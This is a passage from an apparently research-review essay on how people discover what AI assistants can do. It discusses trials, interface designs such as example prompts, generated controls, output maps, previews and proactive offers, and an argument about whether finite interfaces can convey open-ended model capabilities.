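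A trial with 515 high-growth startups had a very different outcome. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) studied what they call the mapping problem, which is discovering where and how AI creates value in a firm's production process. Every startup received access to leading models, credits to pay for them, and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

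The startups that saw the cases found 44% more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside investment fell by 39.5% relative to the other group, while their demand for labour didn't change.

This is the best evidence here that people miss valuable uses because they don't think of them. Both groups had the tools and knew how to operate them, which largely rules out cost and technical skill as explanations. The 44% figure is the most directly relevant. The revenue figure is harder to interpret because the gains were largest among startups at or above the 90th percentile, and the typical startup may have gained much less. The cases also described how companies had changed their teams and business models, so some of the benefit may have come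 from business ideas that had little to do with discovering what a model can do.

The results of the two trials are compatible. The Danish workers learned that ChatGPT could speed up tasks they already did, while the startups saw examples of tasks they might not have considered. If the capability gap is mainly a failure to think of the task, examples should help more than ratings. But the trials also differed in other ways, any of which could explain the results. Founders can usually adopt a tool without asking anyone, and these founders had a ten-week programme and a strong reason to experiment. The Danish workers had two weeks, and many had employers who restricted use.

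Neither trial tested the features in OpenAI's table. A company could test one of them, data analysis, by finding employees who have a licence, permission and spreadsheets but have never used it. It could show a random half of them the feature working on one of their own files, then count how many in each half were using it three months later. A lasting difference would suggest that people hadn't known what the feature could do for them. If most of those shown it tried it once and stopped, lack of need or distrust would be more likely.

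### What changes with experience

People may also discover features by using a product for longer. Anthropic compared February 2026 conversations by people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with conversations by newer users, and used Claude to judge whether each conversation had succeeded. The longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 points when it also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country.

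The longer-term users also spread their requests a little more widely. The ten most common tasks made up 20.7% of their use, compared with 22.2% for newer users. The longer-term users were 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work.

Anthropic considers learning a possible explanation but warns that early adopters may differ from later ones, and that people who got poor results may have left. Those departures alone could produce a difference of this size. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, for an average of 70%. If half of the less successful group leave within six months and nobody's success rate changes, the average rises to 73%. Anthropic could rule this out by following people from the day they sign up and including the early results of those who later leave.

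*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), written by OpenAI staff and two academics whom the company paid, tracked firms that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025. These firms' output tokens grew nearly fourfold by March 2026. New customers can't explain the increase, because the study followed the same firms throughout, and Codex can't either, because it contributed little to the total in that period. But a firm's total also rises when it gives more employees access or when a newer model writes longer answers, and neither requires anyone to discover a new use.

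*Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) surveyed people using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Ratings of the assistant's output quality, clarity and ease of use changed little as people gained experience, while the benefits they reported increased more. The effects were small to moderate. The paper infers that people had learned which parts of their work suited the tool. If so, experience could lead a person to use either more features or fewer. For example, someone who has learned that the assistant handles budgets badly has good reason to stop using it for them.

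## Interfaces that show possibilities before the request

People may slowly discover more of what a product can do as they keep using it, but those who give up early discover very little. Designers have therefore tried to show some of the possibilities before the user has worked out a full request.

| Design | What the archivist or the nurse might see | Gap it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Example prompts and galleries | "List the names in this old letter," on the opening screen | Capability |
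| Templates and generated form fields | Boxes for the toast's length, its tone and who will be in the room | Instruction |
| Sets of varied outputs | Forty short toasts that she can sort by tone | Intentionality |
| Feedforward (information about a result before the user asks for it) | An outline of the toast while she is still typing | Intentionality |
| Directories of skills, apps and plugins | A named tool for reading old handwriting | Capability |

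An interface closes the archivist's capability gap only if it leads her to use an ability she didn't know the system had. Most evaluations of these designs didn't measure this. A design can make people more satisfied, or make a task they already had in mind easier, without teaching them anything new about the system.

### Example prompts and tutorials

ChatGPT's sample prompts are a simple case. A newcomer who picks one and reads the answer learns that the product can do the task, how to word the request and what kind of result to expect. A good example narrows all three gaps, but only for tasks like the one it shows. A sample request for a birthday poem doesn't help the archivist with her register. A gallery of several hundred examples is more likely to include old handwriting, but she would have to browse until she found it.

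Examples led founders to new uses for AI in the startup trial, but those founders studied other companies' cases for weeks, which is very different from glancing at four suggestions on a screen.

People also look for examples outside the product. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (Liu, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 159 artists and hobbyists about how they preferred to learn image generators. About 53% chose third-party tutorials, such as YouTube videos, 30% preferred to experiment, and only 13% chose the official tutorials.

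The researchers then built a tutorial called Peek-Box and tried it with 17 people. In one part, the user sees several cards, each with a prompt underneath. Clicking a card flips it to show the picture its prompt produced. One picture lacks something requested in its prompt, and the tutorial then explains that the generator gives some words more weight than others. Each participant did two tasks with the tutorial and two by experimenting, with up to seven minutes for each task.

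With the tutorial, participants were slightly more satisfied (3.91 compared with 3.36 on a five-point scale) and slightly less confused (2.33 compared with 2.68). Liu and colleagues caution that these ratings don't measure whether the tutorial worked. One man said he was "not confused" by a task even though his first few pictures lacked the cat that was supposed to be the main subject. Four participants resisted the tutorial because they felt guidance might limit their creativity.

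The tutorial mainly explained how a generator handles a prompt. One participant learned from it why the generator might not have followed her instruction to zoom in, which helps with the instruction gap. Such explanations could also correct mistaken beliefs that keep people from discovering what a system can do. Five participants thought the generator searched for pictures online and combined them, and another five thought it retrieved them from an existing dataset. Someone who believes this may never ask for a picture that nobody has made before. But the researchers chose the tasks, so the study doesn't show whether anyone went on to ask for something new.

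### When examples narrow people's ideas

Seeing an example can make it harder to think of anything else, an effect that design researchers call fixation. In experiments by Jansson and Smith, people who saw a sample solution produced about as many designs as people who didn't, but their designs were more like the sample.

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when people can also use an image generator. Sixty people had 20 minutes to sketch as many ideas as possible for a chatbot's avatar. Everyone saw the same sample avatar, which had 14 distinctive features. A third worked unaided, a third could use Google Image Search, and a third could use the image generator Midjourney. Two raters counted how many of the sample's features each sketch repeated.

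The paper's estimates imply roughly 3.3 repeated features per sketch for people working unaided, 4.6 for those with image search and 4.9 for those with Midjourney. The last two figures are close, so the extra copying may have come more from looking at pictures than from AI. People with Midjourney probably also produced fewer and less varied sketches than those working unaided, but the evidence is weaker. The difference in the number of sketches disappears when the analysis accounts for time spent sketching.

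Some Midjourney users avoided fixating on the sample avatar but fixated on Midjourney's images instead. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement. It matters for any interface that tries to widen people's ideas by showing them generated results.

Other research has found the opposite effect. *Inkspire* (2025) cites DesignAID, which uses language models and image generators to show people a large, diverse set of ideas, and which inspired them more than search-based tools did. The variety of the examples people see may therefore matter more than whether they see any.

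These studies are about ideas for a design. None of them tested whether examples shape people's ideas of what a system is for, though someone who sees four sample prompts for writing emails may well conclude that the product is for writing emails.

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) had 61 non-experts use one of two browser tools, PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, to learn how language models work. Of the 32 people using PatchLens, 21 wrote their own prompts, compared with only one of the 29 using Transformer Explainer, which also accepts custom text. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already filled in, which may have discouraged people from writing their own. But the tools differ in many other ways, and PatchLens is built around comparing two prompts, so the filled-in sentence may not be the main reason.

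### Templates and generated controls

A template is a prewritten prompt with blanks, which software fills in with the user's answers to a form. *Prompt Middleware* (2023) describes this as a layer between the interface and the model, which can also contain expert knowledge. A speechwriter designing a template for toasts might include a box for subjects to avoid. To fill it in, the nurse would have to decide whether to mention the manager's late husband, which she might not have considered otherwise.

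The drawback of templates is that somebody has to write one for every kind of task. A fixed form that covers many tasks can offer only general choices, such as length and level of expertise, and may miss what is particular to the user's work.

Drosos, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Prompt Middleware*, had a language model generate the form instead. The process has four steps:

1. The user types a first prompt, for example a request to explain a spreadsheet formula.
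2. One model reads the prompt and generates a few controls for it. For the formula, these were the level of detail, the areas to focus on and the learning objective. It also selects an initial setting for each.
3. A second model answers the prompt using those settings.
4. The user changes a setting, such as the learning objective from "applying the formula" to "troubleshooting," and the second model rewrites its answer.

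The user can also ask for a new control in plain language, or pin a useful one so that it applies to later prompts.

The researchers compared these generated controls with a fixed set in a test with 16 people, nearly all of them regular users of generative AI. Each person tried both versions on tasks such as understanding a piece of code or learning how to visualise sales data. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the generated controls as more effective for steering the answers (6.44 versus 5.81) and felt less need for further control (2.75 versus 4.44). But the two versions did not differ significantly in how successful participants felt, how hard they had to think, or how confident they were that they could answer questions about the material (the researchers did not test whether they could).

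The fixed controls did significantly better on one of the six tasks, explaining Python code. This may be a fluke, because only eight people used each version on each task. With six independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26%.

People also had trouble predicting what a control would do. One person found that changing the level of expertise also changed the number of examples. Several dealt with this by clicking through the settings to see how the answer changed, which worked because the system rewrote the answer immediately.

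Almost all of these results concern ease and satisfaction. The only sign that someone discovered an ability is one participant's remark that some of the generated options "were things that I would maybe assume the system couldn't handle." The study didn't record whether this participant then used those options successfully. A better test would be to ask people beforehand which tasks they think the system can do, let them bring their own work, and count how often they succeed at tasks they had ruled out.

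The test also had no group using an ordinary chat box. Drosos and colleagues left one out because their earlier survey of 38 employees had shown a strong wish for more control. But that wish isn't evidence that either form gives better results than typing a follow-up message.

Another limitation is that the system generates controls only after the user has sent a prompt. The nurse would still benefit because she asks for a toast, but the archivist never asks about reading handwriting, so she would see no controls for it. The fixed controls were on screen from the start, and the participant who commented on the unexpected options also said the fixed ones had helped them work out what to ask for. A product could show a few general choices first and generate specific ones after the user sends a prompt.

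Microsoft, where the researchers worked, has since released the approach as Promptions, a free toolkit for developers. *Promptions helps make AI prompting more precise with dynamic UI controls* suggests using it in customer support, education and medicine. Those uses are more demanding than the study's, particularly medicine, where a patient may not know which option to choose.

### Many results at once

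A chat product normally shows the user only one of the many answers the model could have written. *Luminate* (Suh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a writing tool that shows many of them. Suppose the nurse asks it for a retirement toast. The model first lists ways toasts can differ, such as tone, setting or formality, and possible values for each. The software then picks a random value for each of these dimensions, has the model write a toast to match, and repeats this until it has 40. The nurse sees the toasts as dots on a map, which she can arrange by one or two dimensions. She can zoom in to read a toast, save the ones she likes, or add a new value and ask for more.

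Luminate mainly addresses the intentionality gap. The nurse had little to judge a single toast against, but now she can compare a dry one with a sentimental one. She may also notice a dimension she hadn't thought of. One writer who tested the tool said it made him consider how much empathy his text should show.

Fourteen professional writers tried Luminate for up to 25 minutes each. They gave it 82 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire about support for creativity, and ten preferred it to their usual tools for creative writing. Eleven agreed that it had helped them understand the AI's abilities and limitations, and 13 agreed that they could now foresee the range of responses to their prompts.

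The study had no control group using a different tool, and the researchers didn't check these claims by asking the writers to predict what the model would do. All of the writers had already used AI in their work and knew it could write stories and emails. They seem to have learned more about their own writing tasks than about the model. Both kinds of knowledge help people decide what to ask, but Luminate's success with writers is weak evidence that it would help someone who doubts that a model can do a task at all.

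Participants also rated Luminate more enthusiastically than they used it. They explored an average of 14 responses, about 8% of those Luminate wrote for them. They used the buttons for sorting by dimension less than twice on average, and some never used them. Several found 40 responses overwhelming and suggested starting with fewer.

Even 40 responses are only about one in 100,000 of the possible combinations. In the study, Luminate could generate up to five dimensions with eight values each and three with five values each, which allows about four million combinations. The sample is still useful if it includes the differences that matter to the writer, but the model generates the dimensions, and they were sometimes poor. "Creativity" was always included as a scale, although writers rarely want a less creative text, and gender was included as a dimension when someone asked what the world thinks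 of Peruvian food.

Participants thought that seeing many options would help them avoid fixation. That seems to conflict with the avatar experiment, in which Midjourney also produced several pictures for each prompt. Suh and colleagues would explain the difference by saying that Luminate varies its results, while ordinary generators tend to produce similar pictures. This is plausible, but their study didn't measure fixation. A fairer test would give two groups the same writing task and the same number of drafts, but deliberately vary the drafts for only one group.

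Eight of the writers used Luminate for about two weeks after the study, and all still preferred it for brainstorming. They had volunteered to continue, so they were probably the ones who liked it most. One, who had more than 30 years' experience, said he felt he knew the basics and would normally start searching online forums for "advanced applications for the tool that I hadn't thought of yet." Luminate gave him a map of 40 drafts, but he still wanted to see how other people used the tool.

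### Previews of the answer

Feedforward shows users what an action will produce before they take it. A button label is a simple example. In *Feedforward in Generative AI*, Min and Xia (2025) propose previews for four kinds of AI product, including chat.

In their design for a chat product, when the user pauses partway through typing a prompt, the interface shows the main topics of the likely answer, an outline, and a small map of blocks indicating its length. Before sending the request, the user can correct the outline by deleting a heading or by rewriting the prompt, which updates the outline. The nurse would have seen "dedication" and "well-earned rest" in the outline and could have asked for her own stories before the model wrote the toast.

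In a document editor, a slider for formality could show sample phrases as the user moves it. An agent working in a web browser could show where it will click next. If someone on a shopping site asks to see only linen couches, the software might filter the current list, run a new search or build a separate list, and a preview would show which of these it was going to do.

Min and Xia identify three choices for designers: the form of the preview, its level of detail, and whether users can edit it. Users who can edit the preview can also use it to write the prompt, so *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025) treats feedforward as a kind of generated control.

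The proposal came with prototypes but no user study. An older experiment, *GANSlider* (2022), tested previews, but its participants controlled an image generator with sliders instead of text prompts. They had to adjust the sliders until they reproduced a given image. With previews, they switched between sliders less often and overshot less. The previews probably took extra time to look at, and a few people found them distracting. Participants could also complete the task without previews, so the benefit was a more deliberate way of working.

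Unlike the slider previews, a text preview can describe a result that the model can't produce. If the archivist asked for the names and dates in her register, the preview might outline a table with columns for the child, the parents and the date. The model could write that outline even if it couldn't read any of the handwriting. The outline would be useful for showing how the model had understood her request, but it could give her false confidence that the model can fulfil it. To check, she would need a sample of the actual work, such as one transcribed entry.

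### Lists of functions

Skills and plugins package abilities under names, so a product can list them. OpenAI's GPT Store, which opened in January 2024, is a directory of customised versions of ChatGPT made by other people. A user browses a category or searches, reads a short description, and opens a version to chat with it. A directory like this addresses the capability gap because each entry names something the user could do. But the name doesn't show how well the tool does it, and the user still has to write the request.

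A product can also list its basic features. After finding hundreds of requests for abilities that a chatbot lacked, O'Brien and colleagues suggested a row of icons or a standard "specs sheet" covering common features such as web search and running code. The list would have to describe the product as well as the model. They add that showing which common features are missing may be more important.

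That advice suits people who overestimate a product, like those in the logs, but people who underestimate it need to see what it has. A short specs sheet could show both what the product has and what it lacks. The researchers haven't tested the idea with users.

OpenAI's weekly figures for plugins and skills don't show whether directories work, because they include all use, regardless of how it began. An employee may have found a plugin by browsing, or a colleague may have set it up for her. A company could tell these cases apart by recording which entries people open from the directory and then asking them whether they already knew about the function.

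Long directories also bring back the vocabulary problem that Furnas and colleagues described in the 1980s. A list of several thousand tools is too long to read, so the user has to search it and guess a suitable word. The archivist might type "handwriting" when looking for a tool that its maker has called "transcription" or "palaeography." Modern search software can match words by meaning, which solves much of this, but it doesn't help an archivist who is sure no such tool exists and so never searches.

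## Systems that work out the request with the user

Another approach is to make the system responsible for closing the gulf of envisioning. It could ask for a missing detail, help the user decide what she wants, choose the model and tools for her, or offer help before she asks. Offering help first could reach the archivist, who wouldn't benefit from a longer directory because she never searches it. The other methods begin with a request, so they suit people like the nurse.

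### Asking for a missing detail

A clarifying question works when the user knows the answer but didn't think to include it. If a chatbot asks the archivist how old her register is, she can answer in a few words. In the Oxford medical study, GPT-4o advised lying down in a dark room, but it might have given different advice if it had asked how the headache began.

Developers can train models to ask such questions. In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested CollabLLM, a model trained this way, on 800 factual questions, half of them ambiguous. A simulated user answered any request for clarification. CollabLLM's answers matched the accepted ones slightly better than those of the ordinary Llama model it was based on (0.197 compared with 0.174, where 1 is a perfect match).

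Questions also take up the user's time, so *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents a budget for interruptions. Exchanges that the task requires don't count against the budget, but a message that adds anything optional does.

### When the user has no answer yet

The nurse can't describe her own humour, so "What tone would you like?" is a poor question to ask her. The DiscoverLLM paper gives an example of someone who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and feels that the first draft isn't right, but can't tell why. They suggest a "unique tone" but aren't sure what type when the model asks. An emotional draft feels like "too much" and a toned-down one "too distant." They realise only after reading both that they want an essay that is restrained but still revealing.

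A system clarifies an intent by getting the user to state a preference she already has. A user who doesn't yet have a preference forms an intent as she arrives at one, often by reacting to drafts.

DiscoverLLM trains language models to help users work out what they want. Nobody can observe what a real user hasn't yet realised, so it uses simulated users built from finished works, such as short stories. A language model lists the specific requirements that a story meets, then makes them vaguer in steps, so that "a tabby cat" becomes "a cat" and then "a pet." Each work yields about 27 preferences, arranged in trees with the vague ones at the top and the specific ones below.

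At first, the simulated user has discovered only some of the vague preferences. A specific one comes within reach once the user has discovered the one above it. If *I*ₜ is the set discovered by turn *t*, and *R*(*I*ₜ) is the set within reach, then after the assistant's reply *r*ₜ the new set is

*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ {*v* ∈ *R*(*I*ₜ) : φ(*r*ₜ, *v*) = 1}

Here φ is 1 if the reply raises preference *v* directly or satisfies it in a draft, and 0 otherwise. A user who knows only that she wants a pet in her poem can't answer "What type of pet?", but a draft about a cat can show her that she wants a cat. A near miss, such as a draft about a dog, adds 0.25 towards a threshold set at random between 0 and 1. Passing the threshold makes the preference for a cat "emerging," and the user can then hint at it ("maybe a smaller animal?"). Passing it again makes the preference discovered.

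The training rewards each reply for the preferences it uncovers, minus a penalty for length. For most of the training, the reward for a reply of *n* tokens was

(|*I*ₜ₊₁| − |*I*ₜ|) − min(0.001 × max(0, *n* − 250), 1)

A reply of 650 tokens that uncovers two preferences scores 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. The penalty can't exceed 1, so uncovering another preference always makes up for the extra words.

To produce training data, the researchers had two OpenAI models reply at each turn and marked the higher-scoring reply as the better one. They then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to imitate the better replies, to favour them over the worse ones, or both. They also trained one version of Qwen directly with simulated users.

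### What the training achieved

The main test measured the percentage of preferences that simulated users had discovered after five turns. It left out preferences that every model uncovered and those that none did. These are the best scores with and without the training:

| Task | Llama without | Llama with | Qwen without | Qwen with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 38.2 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
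| Technical writing | 49.1 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Drawing | 45.6 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 48.9 |

The table may slightly overstate how well the method works, because it shows the best of three or four trained versions for each task. Still, the average gain for Llama persisted when the researchers ran the simulated user on other language models.

The untrained Qwen model spent nearly every turn revising a single draft, while the best trained version alternated between offering several options and developing one of them. Simply instructing Llama to help users discover what they wanted lowered its drawing score from 45.6 to 40.0. The model mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer.

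That failure comes partly from the simulation, in which users can't answer questions about preferences they haven't discovered. A real person might think for a minute and come up with an answer. The simulated users' preferences also come from a finished work, so there is always something definite to find.

The researchers then had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the plain version and 72% for the version that only had instructions to help users explore. If the groups were equal in size, the trained version's lead over the plain one is one person out of 25. However, the trained version earned high ratings earlier in the conversation. Some participants felt it had anticipated their thoughts, but others found its options "overwhelming," and one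 complained that it had deleted an idea they had wanted it to adjust.

### Offers nobody asked for

An assistant with access to the archivist's computer could notice two hundred photographs of handwriting next to a half-typed spreadsheet and offer to transcribe a page. She would learn about this ability without having thought to ask. *Proactive Computing* (2026) argues that such systems should aim to make appropriate offers that people accept, rather than as many offers as possible.

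People accept only a minority of an assistant's suggestions in at least some settings. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) studied writers using an assistant that made 1,100 unprompted suggestions. The writers asked it to carry out 22% of them and accepted 84% of the text it then wrote. They used some of the other suggestions as inspiration and ignored many. They also ignored suggestions when they already knew what to write next, so an ignored suggestion wasn't necessarily a bad one.

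Programmers were wary of a similar assistant in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026). Of the 15 who completed the five-day study, 27% rated its suggestions reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. One participant said most suggestions were exactly what they wanted, which fits the study's finding that people were more receptive when the assistant behaved as they expected.

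Timing can determine whether an offer helps. In interviews for *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), 24 developers found a suggestion supportive during a natural pause and disruptive while they were writing code, even when its quality was the same. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), an assistant might propose a meeting to a simulated user based on an email the user hadn't opened yet. The simulated users accepted only 16% of proposals by Gemma, a Google model, without first looking for more information.

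Users also differ in how much help they want. *Pro²Assist* (2026) tested a smart-glasses assistant that guides people through practical tasks. Its 20-person study found the guidance especially useful for people learning a task but potentially intrusive for experienced users. Another 20-person study, *ProAgent* (2025), found that people valued specific information, such as arrival times and price comparisons, but often saw general questions about whether they needed help as unnecessary interruptions.

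Acceptance rates don't show whether people learned about an ability from the offer or already knew about it. To find out, researchers would first have to ask people what they think the system can do, as with generated controls.

Proactive assistance has already reached consumer products. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company introduced "dots," agents that keep working on a user's goals between conversations, in September 2026. A month later, it began letting dots text updates to some US subscribers without being asked.

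### GPT-5's router and what replaced it

OpenAI has also tried automating one of the user's choices. According to its *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), users no longer needed to choose the "right" model once GPT-5 was released in August 2025. A program called a router sent each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned before answering. According to the *GPT-5 system card*, the router chose a model based on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools needed, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this." OpenAI trained it on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct.

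Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics blamed the router for GPT-5's disappointing debut. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, OpenAI soon brought back manual settings, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected most people to want the automatic setting.

In December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching between models for free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan (Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) dates the notice to 11 December). According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a secondary summary, the router that did the switching had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months. But it had also reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, apparently because users preferred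 faster answers.

The rise to 7% suggests that the router turned on reasoning for many people who wouldn't have chosen it themselves. They didn't have to learn that the feature existed, so once OpenAI removed the router, anyone who had benefited without noticing had to find the setting or do without reasoning.

On 14 September 2026, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers too, except for safety purposes. They now use a slider to choose how much reasoning ChatGPT uses for an answer. In October, OpenAI automated a different choice with a version of GPT-6 that selects whether to answer with text, a diagram or an interactive tool. Someone who asks how to divide a restaurant bill might get a working bill splitter and learn that ChatGPT can make one.

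### Is it enough to state a goal?

If agents become capable enough, perhaps nobody will need to discover what they can do. A homeowner who wants a dry cellar doesn't need to know how a pump works. She describes the problem to a builder, who chooses the method and asks about anything unclear. Users could likewise describe a goal to an agent that could plan, pick its own tools and ask good questions. On this view, discoverability mattered only because earlier software couldn't turn a goal into a series of steps.

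This argument is convincing about the methods an agent uses. If the archivist asks an agent for a spreadsheet of the baptisms, she doesn't need to know whether it enlarges the photographs or uses a separate handwriting program. But the argument depends on the agent being able to identify tasks it can't do, and the models that Barkan and colleagues tested on coding tasks were overconfident. Ziems and colleagues note that uncertainty about what models can do has remained a problem even as the models have improved.

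The argument is weaker for goals, because people choose them partly by what they think is possible. The archivist would still type the register by hand if she believed no agent could read it. She could instead state a larger goal, such as getting the whole collection online, and let the agent find the tasks within it, and it might then offer to transcribe the register. But to delegate the larger goal, she has to believe that an agent could help with it, and give it access to her files. OpenAI instructs users of dots to set a goal, connect the apps the agent needs, and define what it can do on its own, which is hard to do well without some idea of what the agent can do.

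A system that guesses what people want may also influence what they want. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant has more influence over people who start with no direction. Their simulation can't detect this influence, because a simulated user can discover only the preferences already in its preference tree. The reward counts how many preferences emerge, so training on it can't teach a model to avoid giving users new ones.

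Real users' agreement can also be hard to interpret. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined 395 proposals in WildChat conversations where a chatbot said how it would proceed, and found that users often carried on without explicitly agreeing. Several participants in the writing study also worried that their ideas would narrow too early if the assistant wrote for them at every suggestion.

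Ordinary chatbots also influence people, so this objection applies to them too. A user who receives one polished draft may fixate on it, and Kim and colleagues argue that exploring options in small steps leaves the user with more control. That is plausible, but their study doesn't settle it. People reversed a preference in only four of the 75 conversations, which could mean that the model had identified what they wanted or that they went along with an early suggestion. Researchers could test this by showing similar people different options for the same toast, then asking everyone to choose from a common set. If people's choices depended on the options they saw first, the assistant would have shaped their preferences.

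Finally, users who didn't form the intention themselves may be unable to judge the result, which is the intentionality gap again. One reply is that people can recognise what they want even if they can't describe it, as the nurse would when she read a toast in her own dry style. Another is that the system can show how it has interpreted the request. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a version of ChatGPT that could outline its plan before answering, so that users could correct it. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat interface that lists the goals it infers from the user's messages and explains how each reply addresses them. In a study with 20 people, those using it spent less time and effort on a writing task than those using an ordinary chat.

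These displays help users catch a misunderstood goal, but they can't show whether the goal was good. Recognition also works only for options users see. Kim and colleagues give the example of an agent that books an efficient trip but misses an unconventional option the traveller would have liked. The traveller could find nothing wrong with the flights and hotels and still not know about that option.

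## Whether a finite interface can communicate an open-ended capability set

Any interface that shows possibilities, like the travel-booking agent in Kim and colleagues' example, can leave out one that the user would have liked. It shows a handful of options, while a general-purpose model can do far more. No list of the model's abilities can be complete, because people can always combine old tasks or think of new ones. Perhaps no finite interface could communicate such an open-ended set.

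Several authors hold parts of this argument, but none of them sets it out in full. A reconstruction might go as follows:

1. The abilities of a general-purpose model have no complete list.
2. An interface can convey only a finite amount.
3. To convey an ability, an interface has to display it.
4. Therefore, most of the model's abilities go unconveyed.

Vafa and colleagues come close to the first premise when they write that language models can perform many tasks, "not all of which can be enumerated." Subramonyam and colleagues similarly hold that these systems can do more than anyone programmed in advance. A model with a maximum prompt length accepts only finitely many prompts, so mathematically a complete list of them exists. But the premise holds in practice, because nobody could write out or read that list, and people would still have to work out which prompts amounted to tasks worth doing.

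The second premise is safer. Furnas (1997) assumes the same small screen and limited user time in *Effective View Navigation*, which analyzes how people find things in huge collections.

The third premise is the weakest part of the argument and has no obvious author. People rely on it when they object that four sample prompts leave out nearly everything a chatbot can do.

### Describing abilities without listing them

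A calculator with an eight-digit display can add about 10^16 different pairs of numbers. The four-word description "adds any two numbers" covers all of them, including pairs that nobody has ever added. That description is enough because the calculator adds every pair correctly. If it got one sum in twenty wrong at random, people would still know from the description what the calculator was for, but they wouldn't know which answers to trust.

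The cost of a complete description depends on how regular the failures are. Suppose a model attempts a million types of task and fails at 5% of them. If the failures are scattered at random, the least information that can identify them is, on average, this much per task:

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.286 bits

This quantity is called entropy, and one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Each task needs less than one bit because success is already more likely than failure. For a million tasks, the total is about 286,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes. A phone could easily store that, but a person couldn't take it in. English carries about one bit per letter by a common estimate, so the exact map of successes and failures would fill a book of roughly 50,000 words.

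If the 50,000 failures are instead all the tasks that need today's news, one sentence can describe them. A simple rule with 100 exceptions falls in between. Listing the exceptions adds at most 2,000 bits, about a page of text, because 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one task from a million.

An experiment in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) shows how useful a simple rule can be. Researchers deliberately built weaknesses into the AI players in a combat game. One player stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the user had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this rule could avoid the failure by drawing enemies out of that quadrant.

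Even when failures are random, a one-sentence description of a system can be useful. "Succeeds at 95% of tasks" doesn't identify the other 5%, but it may be enough to decide whether to try. By Vafa and colleagues' rule for when to use a model, a 95% chance of success justifies using it unless a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The nurse can therefore ask for a toast without knowing which tasks the system fails at. Someone asking about a drug dose needs to know more or have a way to check the answer.

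The third premise is therefore false as stated. If a short description predicts where the model will succeed, an interface can convey an ability without displaying it.

### How regular are real models?

Current models probably fall between the two extremes, but it isn't clear where. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a general-purpose system's capabilities are difficult to measure reliably, and its test results depend heavily on the examples chosen. Its strengths also differ significantly from a human's, so people learn less from a short description such as "good at contract law" when it describes a model than when it describes a lawyer.

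Broad headings don't reliably show users which tasks a system can do. When Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o explore its own abilities, the 1,330 new tasks fell into 25 clusters, averaging about 53 tasks each. A screen has room for 25 headings, but the software grouped the tasks by the similarity of their descriptions, and a model can succeed at one task and fail at another with a similar description.

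Users may also miss a pattern that a designer could state in a sentence. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people worked with an assistant that judged whether blood vessels in a video were flowing or stalled. Afterwards, 72% said they didn't know or were unsure what types of errors it made. Most thought it was wrong equally often about flowing and stalled vessels, even in the groups whose assistant the researchers had tuned to make one kind of error more often. This assistant did only one task, so users of a general-purpose model have a much harder pattern to learn.

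Vafa and colleagues' example of the arithmetic and calculus models is one case of a general result they prove. If two models are neither perfect nor useless, and the first correctly answers every question that the second does, there is always some way for people to choose their questions that makes the second model perform better in use. The proof shows that such choices are possible, but not how often people make them.

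### Any task in seven choices

An interface can present its capabilities in stages. Suppose a menu shows eight options, and each choice opens another eight. Seven choices can distinguish 8^7 = 2,097,152 tasks, more than enough for the hypothetical million tasks. Someone who takes five seconds over each choice would reach a task in 35 seconds. Reading through a list of the same million tasks, eight per screen, could take 125,000 screens.

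Furnas explains that the number of steps needed to reach an item grows in proportion to the number of items in a scrolling list, but only with the logarithm of that number in a balanced tree. Reaching any one of a billion tasks would take only ten choices from menus of eight.

But a short route doesn't help someone who can't find it. Furnas shows that each label has to describe everything that can be reached through it, not just the next screen. Someone looking for cats in a biological classification can choose "animal" and then "vertebrate" because each label is true of everything on its branch. Links on the early web mostly described only the next page, and Furnas gives this as a basic reason people couldn't find things there by clicking.

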